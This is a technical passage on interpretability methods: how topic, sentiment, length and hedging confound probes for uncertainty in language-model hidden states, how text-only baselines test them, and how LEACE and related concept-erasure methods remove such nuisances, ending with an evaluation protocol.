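The edit that makes a question ambiguous can also make its topic less clear. Replacing "the ferry Marlin" with "it", for example, removes the words that identify the subject. The lost words differ from pair to pair, so their individual effects should mostly average out, but the shift from specific to vague wording occurs in every pair and remains in the average difference.

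Topic is a much larger problem when the labels come from a model's own mistakes, because those examples usually have no matched partner. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, examined datasets for predicting whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. In ParaRel, a collection of factual prompts from 31 domains, LLaMA-3-8B answered nearly all questions correctly in some domains and nearly all incorrectly in others, so a classifier could do well by recognising the domain.

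Two other properties of the questions had a similar effect. In the Mintaka dataset, the model was right on 73% of yes/no questions but only 40% of questions with a numerical answer. Some questions had incomplete answer keys. For the question of which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, ParaRel accepts only "physics", so "mathematics" counts as an error. A classifier trained on such labels can learn to predict errors on questions about a person's field of work because the answer key omits correct answers.

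Topic labels are usually easy to get, because the author of the dataset knows what each passage is about. If there are no labels, one can group the passages by similarity. Both members of a pair get the same label, and the differences between the topics' average hidden states give the topic directions. Ten topics can differ along up to nine independent directions, so there is generally more than one topic direction. Coarse labels miss part of the variation, as when the label "sport" covers both football and chess.

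### Sentiment

Uncertain texts often contain bad news. In the *U-Space* pair about a shipment, for example, a charge "was never recorded". If most uncertain texts report that something got lost, went wrong or remains unknown, every difference vector may include a shift towards negative sentiment. Subtraction removes only the sentiment that both versions of a story share. Deleting a neutral sentence, as in the ferry data, is less likely to introduce such a shift.

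There is less evidence for sentiment than for the other nuisances. Canavan and colleagues list it among the features that may be more salient to a model than truth, but the natural features they tested were political leaning, toxicity and other forms of incivility. It seems plausible that sentiment affects uncertainty data in the same way, but how much is an open question.

People or a sentiment classifier can rate the sentiment of each text. The relevant measure is the average difference within pairs, because a small but regular shift can be hard to see in the overall distributions if the stories range from cheerful to tragic.

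It is better to fit a sentiment direction on separate pairs in which only sentiment changes. In the ferry passage, one could add "Passengers love it" to one version and "Passengers hate it" to the other, and leave the year of purchase in both. The mean difference between the versions then gives a sentiment direction, as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" did for emotion. One can also write uncertain texts with positive sentiment. For example, "The charge was a pleasant surprise" leaves the amount as unknown as "was never recorded" does.

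### Length

Pairing does not cancel length differences, and which member is longer depends on the edit. The uncertain member is shorter in the ferry data and in the pair about John and Anna, but longer in rewrites that insert "possibly" or "it seems that". Two datasets with opposite length biases could each have highly consistent difference vectors and still disagree in their mean differences, partly because of length.

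Length is the easiest nuisance variable to measure, by counting the tokens up to the position of the hidden state with the model's tokenizer. The logarithm of the count may be a better measure than the count itself, because ten extra tokens probably change the hidden state more in a short sentence than in a long document.

Comparing lengths within pairs is just as important. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng et al., 2025) studied how people judge the reasoning that AI models give for moral verdicts. It used hedged, neutral and confident versions of each piece of reasoning and checked that the tone had not changed the length. The versions differed by 1.5 tokens on average, and a one-way analysis of variance found no significant difference in length ($p > 0.30$).

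The difference is small, and the check was reasonable for a study of human readers. But a one-way analysis of variance is the wrong test for paired hidden states, because it ignores which texts belong together. Suppose there are 400 pieces of reasoning whose lengths have a standard deviation of 40 tokens, and each hedged version is longer than its confident version by an average of 1.5 tokens, with a standard deviation of 3. Comparing the two groups would give a standard error of about 2.8 tokens, too large to detect the difference, while comparing within pairs would give a standard error of 0.15, small enough to detect it easily. The mean difference vector averages the differences within pairs, so it would include the effect of those 1.5 tokens, although that effect is probably tiny.

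Matching length can also introduce new differences. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 519 prompts and varied only the training answers. One set contained short, restyled answers (median 143 characters), and another contained a teacher model's raw answers (median 1,076). To control for length, Han cut each raw answer at a sentence boundary to about the length of its restyled counterpart.

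The lengths then matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996. But the raw answers tended to state a position at the start and add questions and qualifications later, so the cut removed mostly questions and qualifications. The table shows how the content changed.

| Share of answers with | Raw answers | Raw answers cut to length |
|---|---|---|
| a hedge | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| a clarifying question | 33.7% | 8.7% |
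| a request for more information | 25.4% | 7.1% |
| a formatted list | 58.0% | 15.2% |

Han then built a fourth set of answers that were short but kept the hedges and questions. Of these, 15.2% ended with a question, compared with 3.1% of the restyled answers and 4.6% of the raw ones, because a short answer that includes a clarifying question usually has to end with it.

These differences left the results hard to interpret. Han measured how often the fine-tuned models gave a definite answer to ambiguous questions when they should have said that the answer was unknown. On average over three training runs, this rate rose by 0.82 percentage points with the restyled answers, fell by 0.49 with the truncated ones and fell by 1.53 with the raw ones. With the fourth set, the changes in the three runs were −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points. Han concluded that the experiment could not identify which feature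 of the answers was responsible for the changes.

The same problem would arise, and might be worse, if researchers used Han's answers for probing, which Han did not build them for. If matching for length makes more of the uncertain texts end in a question mark, the two groups will differ at the final token, where researchers often read the hidden state.

Fitting a length direction requires texts that vary in length but not in uncertainty. The neutral edits described earlier, such as deleting the sentence about the forty cars, produce such texts. Comparing all short texts with all long ones would not work, because the shorter text in each ferry pair is also the uncertain one, so the resulting direction would include uncertainty.

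### Hedging words

Hedging words are a confound only if "uncertainty" is meant to refer to something else, such as a missing answer or a likely error. In that case, pairing doesn't control for them, because the edit that creates each pair introduces them. In the rewrites by Park and colleagues, the hedged versions contained significantly more words such as "might", "possibly" and "seems" ($p < 0.001$), and the confident ones contained more words such as "definitely" and "obvious", as intended. If someone used these rewrites as paired data, though, the difference vectors could agree because of these words alone, just as Merin's random words left a readable trace that had nothing to do with the digits he was studying.

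Swapping modal verbs seems cleaner, since it changes only one word. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, built 3,114 such pairs from persuasive claims, such as one that governments and technology companies "must do more" to protect privacy. They masked the modal verb and offered two replacements, for instance "A) Must" and "B) Might". One member of each pair ends with the letter of the certain option, and the other ends with the letter of the uncertain option. The two are otherwise identical, and they read the hidden state at this final letter.

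If "must" is always option A, every pair contains the same change from "A" to "B", and the difference vectors would point in a similar direction even if the verbs had no effect on the hidden states. Swapping the order in half the pairs would cancel the effect of the letters in the mean difference. Sridhar and colleagues instead measured the average distance between the two hidden states. A distance has no sign, so the effect of the letters would remain in it whatever the order.

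In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the distance between paired hidden states rose from 2.67 at the first layer to 31.96 at the last, which was interpreted as growing sensitivity to linguistic uncertainty. However, hidden states usually have larger norms in later layers, so the distance would probably rise for almost any edit. Pairs with two equally certain options, such as "must" and "has to", would be a useful comparison. The verbs also differ in more than certainty, since "governments must do more" expresses an obligation, while "governments might do more" expresses a possibility.

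Hedging can enter the hidden state even when the input contains no hedges, because the state at the end of a prompt also reflects the words the model is about to write. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained a probe to distinguish questions Qwen3-1.7B would refuse to answer from questions it would answer incorrectly. To interpret the probe's direction, Kazei passed it through the part of the model that turns hidden states into scores for the next token. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", including Chinese ones, and the model's refusals nearly always began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

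Kazei also added the direction to the hidden state on 30 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. When the added vector was about as long as the hidden state, 97% of the new answers began with a typical refusal word, but only 30% were refusals. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing the hidden state, produced refusals 37% of the time. So the direction appears to control how the answer begins more than whether the model refuses. An uncertainty direction from the ferry data might have the same problem, since the model would probably begin its reply differently when the date is missing.

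One can count hedges in the input using a fixed list of words. To fit a direction for these hedges without changing the uncertainty, one can hedge a sentence that is irrelevant to the question. For example, if the question asks what year a company bought a ferry, changing "It carries forty cars" to "It probably carries forty cars" doesn't make the year less certain. Measuring hedges in the output requires generating the answers and recording how they begin. The model will refuse to answer some unanswerable questions and guess at others. Comparing the hidden states of these two groups gives a direction for the opening words while answerability stays fixed.

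### Predicting the label from the text alone

Researchers can't list every nuisance in advance, but a text-only baseline gives a broader check. This is a classifier that predicts the label from simple features of the text, such as the number of tokens, certain keywords, the topic, or how often each word occurs. It uses the same training and test split as the hidden-state probe and is scored the same way. If the baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.85 and the probe reaches 0.86, the probe's result is not evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond those features.

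With paired data, how well length predicts uncertainty depends on whether texts are compared within pairs or scored singly. Suppose the deleted ferry sentence has 8 tokens and passage length has a standard deviation of 20 tokens. Length then identifies the uncertain member of every pair, so no probe can do better at telling partners apart. For single texts, length gives an AUROC of only about 0.61, so a probe could do much better. A probe's AUROC for single texts should therefore be compared with 0.61, and its sign agreement within pairs with 100%.

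Seo and colleagues tested how much of the success of hallucination prediction could come from the question alone. They used sBERT, a sentence-embedding model that has no access to the hidden states of LLaMA-3-8B. It has only 22.7 million parameters, so its embeddings should capture the topic and type of a question but contain little information about the answer. Yet a classifier based on these embeddings predicted whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

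The highest value came from ParaRel, where a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states did only slightly better. When Seo and colleagues tested both classifiers on domains that were absent from training, both got worse, but the text-only one lost much more:

| AUROC on ParaRel | Domains seen in training | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| sBERT embedding of the question | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3-8B hidden states | 0.89 | 0.70 |

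Much of the original 0.89 therefore came from recognising domains. But the probe's advantage grew from 0.06 to 0.13 on new domains, which suggests that the hidden states also contain something else. Seo and colleagues interpret this gap as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. However, AUROC values don't add up like independent contributions, and an 8-billion-parameter model may simply recognise obscure or difficult questions better than sBERT does. The gap shows that the hidden states support better predictions than the sBERT embedding of the question, but not that the additional information is about the model itself.

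Kazei compared a hidden-state probe with simpler features that are easier to interpret, using ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some questions cover well-known facts, some cover obscure facts, and the rest cover events after Qwen3-1.7B's training cutoff. The model answered 235 questions correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused the other 147.

Kazei trained four baselines on the questions. The first used the words and two-word phrases in each question. The second used eight simple measurements, including the number of characters, words, digits and capitalised words, and any year mentioned. The third added the domain, and the fourth also added whether the question was well known, obscure or after the cutoff. For each task, the table gives the accuracy of the best baseline, of the probe at its best layer, and of always guessing the more common label.

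| Task | Most common label | Best baseline | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Correct or not, obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% |
| Before or after the cutoff | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |

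The second row shows why the baseline is necessary. The probe beats guessing by 32 percentage points, but simple properties of the question give nearly the same accuracy. The remaining 3 points are within the variation between test splits, so the result is not strong evidence that the model's hidden states reflect whether it knows the answer. Even without any signal, the margin would tend to be slightly positive, because the probe's figure is the best of 29 layers while the baseline's is the best of only four.

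The results for refusals are stronger. The probe beat the best baseline by 7.4 points on all refusals and wrong answers, and by 9.6 points when Kazei kept only questions about events after the cutoff. Both margins are about four times the variation between test splits. All of the model's refusals concerned events after the cutoff, so on the full set a probe could have succeeded partly by recognising recent dates.

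The margin can also be small in one model and large in another. On the trivia datasets PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for correct answers beat the best baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points in Llama 3.2 3B, but by 4.4 and 9.6 points in Qwen3-1.7B.

A text-only baseline can also be too strong. Whether the ferry passage contains the year of purchase depends only on the text, so a capable reader could label every passage correctly without the hidden states. No probe could beat that baseline, even if its direction represented answerability perfectly. For such labels, the baseline should use only nuisance features such as length, vocabulary and topic. The problem does not arise in the same way for labels based on a model's errors, because the text alone does not determine what the model knows.

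Seo and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from the same fact, arguing that detecting unanswerable questions tests reading comprehension because the label is the same for every model, regardless of what it has learned. This is a fair objection to calling such a direction "self-knowledge", but it doesn't apply to the ferry data, where uncertainty means that the passage lacks the answer.

Beating the text-only baseline shows that the hidden states contain more than the simple features, but the mean difference may not point towards this extra information and can still contain a large nuisance. Kazei's probe clearly beat the baseline, yet its direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the difference between the average states of refusals and wrong answers. When Kazei passed this mean difference through the model's output layer, the highest-scoring tokens included "as", "current", "currently"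 and "present". Kazei concluded that the mean difference had picked up topic and references to the present, although some of these words may also come from the wording of the refusals.

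## How LEACE removes a nuisance from hidden states

If an uncertainty direction may partly reflect length or topic, one can remove information about that property from the hidden states and see what is left. This is called concept erasure, and the standard linear method is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, proves that on the data used to fit the edit, no linear probe can predict the erased property from the edited hidden states better than a constant guess. It also proves that no other affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) achieves this on the same data with a smaller change to the hidden states.

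### When a linear probe can do no better than guessing

Let $h$ be a hidden state with mean $\mu$, and let $z$ be its topic, one of $k$ topics. A linear probe predicts the topic from $Ah + b$, where $A$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a bias vector. Training chooses $A$ and $b$ to minimise a loss, which measures how bad the predictions are. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the prediction, meaning that the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss at their average. Squared error and cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, are both convex.

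A constant guess ignores the text and always makes the same prediction, such as the share of each topic in the data. Linear guardedness means that no linear probe predicts the topic better than the best constant guess. This holds if and only if every topic has the same mean hidden state.

To see why equal means are enough, consider all the texts on one topic. By Jensen's inequality, their average loss is at least the loss at their average prediction. Because the probe is linear, their average prediction is its prediction for their average hidden state. If that average is $\mu$ for every topic, then

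$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Ah+b,\,z)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(A\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid z]+b,\,z)\bigr] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(A\mu+b,\,z)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so the probe cannot beat the best one.

For the converse, it is enough to look at cross-entropy. Start from the best constant guess, which gives topic $j$ its share $p_j$, and ask whether small weights would help. Let $z_j$ be 1 for texts on topic $j$ and 0 for all others. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights for topic $j$ is

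$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_j - z_j)\,h\bigr] = p_j\bigl(\mu - \mathbb{E}[h \mid z=j]\bigr).$$

If the mean for some topic differs from $\mu$, the slope is not zero, so a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. A constant guess can therefore be optimal only if all the means are equal.

Up to sign, this expression equals the covariance between the hidden state and the topic label, $\mathrm{Cov}(h, z_j)$. These covariances are the columns of the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{hz}$, so the means are equal exactly when $\Sigma_{hz} = 0$, which makes erasure a linear algebra problem.

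The theorem covers only convex losses, which excludes AUROC and accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one group above another when their means are equal. Suppose every text about sport scores 0, while 90% of texts about law score −1 and the other 10% score 9. Both means are 0, but a random sport text outscores a random law text 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9. Logistic regression would not find such a score, because its optimum on guarded data is a constant prediction, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

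### Deriving the map

An affine edit $r(h) = Ph + b$ changes the cross-covariance from $\Sigma_{hz}$ to $P\Sigma_{hz}$. It achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P$ sends every column of $\Sigma_{hz}$ to zero. Many matrices do this, including $P = 0$, which would erase everything else as well. LEACE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\lVert r(h) - h \rVert^2$. It works in four steps:

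1. Centre the hidden states by subtracting $\mu$.
2. Whiten them by multiplying by $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
3. Project out the nuisance subspace, which is the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{hz}$.
4. Unwhiten by multiplying by $W^{-1}$, and add $\mu$ back.

In one formula, with $\Pi$ for the orthogonal projection onto the nuisance subspace,

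$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(h - \mu).$$

The plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when the states do not vary at all in some directions.

Whitening keeps the change small. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, which can be rotated so that the first few span the nuisance subspace and the rest have no covariance with the nuisance. The edit has to set the weights on the first few to zero. It is best to leave the other weights alone, because the other coordinates are uncorrelated with the first few, so adjusting their weights cannot offset any of the loss and would only add to the change. This reasoning applies to each original coordinate separately, so the same edit is optimal however much each coordinate counts toward the total change.

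For $k$ topics, the map removes at most $k - 1$ directions. The $k$ labels of a text always sum to 1, so their covariances with the hidden state sum to zero, and at most $k - 1$ of them are linearly independent.

A nuisance that is a single number, such as length or a yes/no label, takes up only one direction. With $g = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z)$, the formula becomes

$$r(h) = h - g\,\frac{g^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{g^\top \Sigma^{-1} g} .$$

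For a yes/no label, $g$ is parallel to the difference between the two class means. The numerator, $g^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, is a linear regression's prediction of the nuisance from the hidden state, minus the nuisance's average. So LEACE predicts the nuisance, then subtracts the part of the hidden state that this prediction accounts for.

When LEACE transforms both members of a pair, the mean $\mu$ cancels in the subtraction, so each difference vector $d_i$ becomes $Pd_i$ and the mean difference $\bar d$ becomes $P\bar d$. For the ferry data, $g$ should come from the neutral edits described earlier.

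### A two-dimensional example

Suppose centred hidden states have only two coordinates, and a nuisance takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, with

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the first coordinate covaries with the nuisance, but the two coordinates also covary with each other. Here $\Sigma^{-1}g = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and $g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g = \tfrac12$, so

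$$r(x_1, x_2) = (x_1, x_2) - (x_1 - x_2)\,(1, 0) = (x_2, x_2).$$

The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1 - x_2$, which is $3 + 1 - 2 = 2$. An orthogonal projection would map the state to $(0, x_2)$, and its mean squared change would be the variance of $x_1$, which is 3.

These covariances arise, for example, when $x_1 = x_2 + z + e$, where $e$ is unrelated noise with variance 1. LEACE removes $z + e$ from the first coordinate and keeps $x_2$, whereas the orthogonal projection deletes all three terms. If uncertainty affected only $e$, both edits would erase its effect completely, even though $e$ is unrelated to the nuisance. An exact overlap like this is unlikely in thousands of dimensions, but a partial one is quite possible.

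A new linear probe gets no more information from the smaller edit than from the larger one. After either edit, every linear score is a multiple of $x_2$ plus a constant. More generally, two affine edits that send the same directions to zero allow the same linear scores, so a probe trained afterwards performs equally well on both, as long as training does not penalise large weights. The choice of edit does affect measures that depend on the geometry of the states, such as the cosines between difference vectors and the dot product with the mean difference. It also matters if the model continues its computation from the edited state, because its later layers cannot adapt to the edit.

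An edit with a small average change can still lengthen individual states. In the example, LEACE moves $(0, 3)$ to $(3, 3)$. The *LEACE* paper reports that, when a concept was erased at every layer in turn, the states in some models grew without limit at certain layers. Mixing the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection stopped this growth and preserved linear guardedness. The growth does not compound if someone edits saved states once and only trains probes on them.

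### Length and other numeric nuisances

When the nuisance is a number, such as text length, the guarantee is narrower. No linear regression can predict length with a lower squared error than always guessing the average, but a classifier may still be able to separate short texts from long ones.

Hidden states can have zero covariance with a number even when their mean differs across values of that number. Suppose standardised length $z$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and one coordinate of the hidden state equals $z^2$. That coordinate has zero covariance with $z$, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, yet it perfectly distinguishes medium-length texts from the others.

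Such a leftover could also affect a linear probe for uncertainty. If the ferry passages are shorter than most of the texts used to fit the eraser, deleting a sentence to make the uncertain member of a pair might move $z$ from −1 to −1.4. The surviving coordinate would then rise from 1 to 1.96, and the probe could use it to classify the passages by length rather than uncertainty.

LEACE can erase several numbers at once, so one remedy is to erase $z$ and $z^2$ together. Another is to divide the texts into, say, five length classes and treat these like topics. This gives all five classes the same mean state and removes at most four directions, but it leaves fewer texts for estimating each mean.

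### What other erasers remove

Several older methods also achieve linear guardedness, but they change the hidden states more. Mean projection orthogonally projects out the direction between the two class means. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that this is the same as LEACE when the states have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Hidden states are far from meeting this condition. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends mean projection to several classes by projecting out singular vectors of $\Sigma_{hz}$. If it removes all those with non-zero singular values, it sends the same directions to zero as LEACE, and for two classes it is identical to mean projection.

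Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) instead trains a linear classifier for the nuisance, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats. In the two-dimensional example, a least-squares classifier has weights proportional to $(1, -1)$, because subtracting $x_2$ cancels the part of $x_1$ that is unrelated to the nuisance. Projecting out this direction leaves $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ in both coordinates. That quantity still has a covariance of ½ with the nuisance, so INLP needs a second round. The two rounds together remove the entire variance of the states, which is 4.

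INLP needs many rounds because the direction that best separates two classes is generally not the direction $g$ along which their means differ. The least-squares classifier's weights point along $\Sigma^{-1}g$. When some directions vary much more than others, these weights emphasise the low-variance directions, where even a small gap between the means separates the classes cleanly. Much of the gap can lie in the high-variance directions, and the projection leaves that part in place.

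In an early comparison from 2023, the *LEACE* paper used both methods to erase part of speech (18 tags, such as noun and verb) from the 768-dimensional hidden states of BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. When nearly half of a hidden state's dimensions are gone, a drop in some other ability is weak evidence about the concept one meant to erase.

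RLACE is an adversarial method that trains a linear classifier to predict the nuisance and a projection to prevent that prediction by removing a preset number of dimensions. In a test on short biographies, where the nuisance was the gender of the person described, RLACE brought gender prediction close to chance with a small edit. LEACE brought it to chance and was about a hundred times faster. The accuracy of predicting each person's profession from the hidden states was 79.3% before LEACE removed one direction and 77.3% after, so the edit did little harm in this test.

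The smallest edit of all comes from oracle LEACE, which uses the true value of the nuisance for every text in place of a prediction:

$$r(h, z) = h - \Sigma_{hz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z]) .$$

Here $\Sigma_{zz}$ is the covariance matrix of the labels. The result is the residual from regressing the hidden states on the nuisance, plus the overall mean. For topics, this subtracts the average state of the text's topic and adds the average over all texts. In the example, it subtracts $z$ from $x_1$, a mean squared change of 1.

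| Eraser | What it removes | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | the weight vectors of successive classifiers | 4 |
| Mean projection, SAL | the directions in which class means differ, by orthogonal projection | 3 |
| RLACE | an orthogonal subspace found by adversarial training | 3, if training succeeds |
| LEACE | the part of the state that the predicted nuisance accounts for | 2 |
| Oracle LEACE | the part that the true nuisance accounts for | 1 |

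Oracle LEACE needs a label for every new text. This rules it out for many uses, but not for removing length, which we can always count. Its edit also depends on the label, which can cause a problem with paired data. In the ferry data, the uncertain member of each pair is always shorter, so oracle LEACE shifts the two members by different amounts. If the estimated effect of length is wrong, the edit adds a difference between uncertain and certain texts that the model never produced. Ordinary LEACE applies the same map to every state, so it cannot add information this way.

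The effect of edit size is clearest when the model has to keep working with the edited states. The *LEACE* paper erased part of speech at every layer of several language models and measured how well they still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B scored 0.69 both without any edit and with random subspaces of the same size erased. Its score rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Both methods remove the same directions, so the additional damage from SAL must come from how it treats the rest of the state. Part of that damage may come from the missing shift term, since the SAL version in this comparison did not restore the mean.

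None of these methods accounts for the information one wants to keep. SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE do, which matters when the nuisance is correlated with uncertainty.

### A test on document matching

A study of text embeddings gives some of the clearest evidence that erasing a known nuisance can make the remaining content easier to detect. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a document's language or source from its embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text. They then tested whether the embeddings of documents about the same thing had moved closer together.

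One dataset contained summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. Each summary had a counterpart in another language, and Fan and colleagues counted how often that counterpart was its nearest neighbour among all the documents. With the multilingual model E5-large, this was true for 17.5% of the German and Italian summaries before erasure and 82.6% afterwards. The embeddings evidently already contained the content of each case, but the distances between them had mostly reflected differences in language.

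Erasing the source had a similar effect on clustering. Fan and colleagues clustered a mix of newspaper articles and summaries of congressional bills. For all ten embedding models, the clusters matched the documents' policy topics better after erasure.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The Swiss pairs cover the same cases in each language, so content was nearly balanced across the labels. Fan and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same pool of documents that they searched, where the guarantee holds exactly. Erasure helped most when a single direction explained much of the variance in the original embeddings. Erasure could not add content that a model had failed to represent. With MiniLM, a small model, the share of correct German–Italian matches rose only from 0.3% to 2.3%.

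When Fan and colleagues applied erasers fitted on the political and legal documents to unrelated search and similarity tasks, average performance did not fall. But erasing the source did not help with English news articles, which came from dozens of outlets, many of them contributing only a handful of articles. This is a reason to build uncertainty data from a few broad topics rather than many narrow ones.

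### From the fitting sample to new texts

LEACE estimates the means and covariances from a sample, and its guarantee holds for that sample. He et al. point out that a linear probe fitted to the erased sample has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, so this score is not evidence about new data. Testing the same probe on new texts does not help much, because a probe that outputs a constant scores 0.5 on any data. To test the erasure on new data, one has to train the probe on erased texts that were not used to fit the eraser.

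The error on new texts grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of texts. Suppose a nuisance divides $T$ texts into two classes, with a share $p$ in the first. In whitened coordinates, the estimated gap between the class means has an error variance of about $1/(T p (1-p))$ in each of the $D$ dimensions. Error along the true gap is harmless, since it does not change the direction that LEACE removes. Error in the other $D - 1$ dimensions tilts that direction, so part of the true gap survives. If the error is small relative to the gap, the squared gap that remains on new texts is about

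$$\frac{D - 1}{T\,p\,(1-p)} .$$

The table shows this as the AUROC of the best possible linear probe for the nuisance on new texts. The values are for normally distributed states, two equally common classes and an original gap of 4 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998 before erasure. They include a correction for cases where the error is not small.

| Dimensions | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts | 100,000 texts |
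|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

An eraser fitted on 1,000 texts with full-size hidden states removes very little of the nuisance from new texts, even though erasure looks perfect on the fitting data. A probe trained on a modest number of new texts would find less of the nuisance than the table suggests, because the remaining direction is hard to estimate from so few texts.

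Two methods can reduce the error without collecting many more texts. One is to first reduce the hidden states to a few hundred directions, as Merin did before training his probes, although this discards whatever the other directions contain. The other is to fit the eraser on matched pairs. The formula assumes that the texts are independent, but pairing cancels much of the variation between them, so a few hundred neutral pairs may work as well as several thousand unrelated texts.

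### Traces that linear erasure leaves

Two groups of hidden states can have equal means and still differ. If the states of short texts are more spread out than those of long texts, a small neural network can tell them apart by their distance from the centre, but a linear probe cannot. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore reports the accuracy of a nonlinear probe as a stricter test alongside the linear one, and does not claim complete removal based on the linear test.

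When information about a concept remains after erasure, the reason can be unclear. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) applied LEACE to grammatical concepts such as singular and plural and found that the rest of the hidden state still contained some information about them. The experiments could not show whether the model encoded the concepts nonlinearly or correlations in the data had biased the eraser.

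Nonlinear erasers are designed to remove these traces as well. IGBP trains a neural network to predict the concept, moves the states towards the network's decision boundary, and repeats. Obliviator maps the states to a larger set of nonlinear features and projects out the ones that predict the concept best. Its output may have a different number of dimensions from the original state, in which case it can't be put back into the model.

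In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) also follow a neural network's predictions, but restrict each step to directions in which similar, unedited states vary. This is meant to protect other information by keeping each edited state similar to one the model could have produced. Their best version runs LEACE first, then removes the two main directions in which the classes differ in spread. They report that, across 119 settings, including 13 language models, it removed more of the target concept than earlier methods for the same loss of accuracy on other concepts.

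But stronger erasure usually removes some useful information too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduced LEOPARD, which makes the whole distributions of the classes similar and controls the strength of erasure through the number of dimensions it keeps. In one test on race, reducing the dimensions from 275 to 175 lowered the accuracy of predicting race only from 86.5% to 84.7%, while accuracy on the main task fell from 75.7% to 74.6%. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) introduces a method that penalises any statistical dependence on the concept. In a simulation, the method kept prediction of the concept at chance level and preserved unrelated features almost perfectly, but a feature that depended on the concept became harder to recover as the dependence grew. Better algorithms cannot avoid this loss entirely. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025)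 derives an upper bound on how much information can remain once a representation contains none about the concept.

LEACE is usually the better starting point for checking an uncertainty direction. A mean difference depends only on differences between means, which are what LEACE removes. LEACE also makes the same edit to every text and removes a known number of directions, so its effect can be compared with that of removing the same number of random directions. The result of a nonlinear eraser depends on its training, and if uncertainty becomes harder to read afterwards, it is difficult to tell whether this is because the nuisance is gone or because the eraser damaged the states. A nonlinear eraser becomes more useful when the uncertainty detector is itself a neural network, which could use a difference in spread that LEACE leaves in place.

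## Testing whether uncertainty is still decodable after erasure

If a probe for uncertainty works only because the uncertain texts are shorter, it should stop working once length is erased from the hidden states. We can test this by training a new probe on the edited states and measuring how much of the original performance remains.

### The protocol

For the ferry data, with length as the suspected nuisance, the test has six steps:

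1. Divide the data into an eraser set, a probe set and a test set. Both members of a pair go into the same set, as do all pairs that share a topic or a template.
2. Fit LEACE on the eraser set. For length, use the neutral edits described earlier.
3. Check that the erasure worked. Apply the eraser to the other two sets, train a new probe for length on the probe set and score it on the test set. Use neutral edits here too, because in the original pairs a probe could infer length from uncertainty. If the probe clearly beats guessing, the eraser needs more texts or fewer dimensions.
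4. Train one uncertainty probe on the unedited states of the probe set and another on the erased states. Score both on the test set.
5. Compute retention, with an interval from resampling the test topics.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with control erasures, which remove the same number of directions without targeting length.

Retention is the share of above-chance performance that survives. With $A$ for AUROC,

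$$\text{retention} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{before}} - 0.5} .$$

With only a few hundred pairs, one can rotate the three roles among the topics and average the results.

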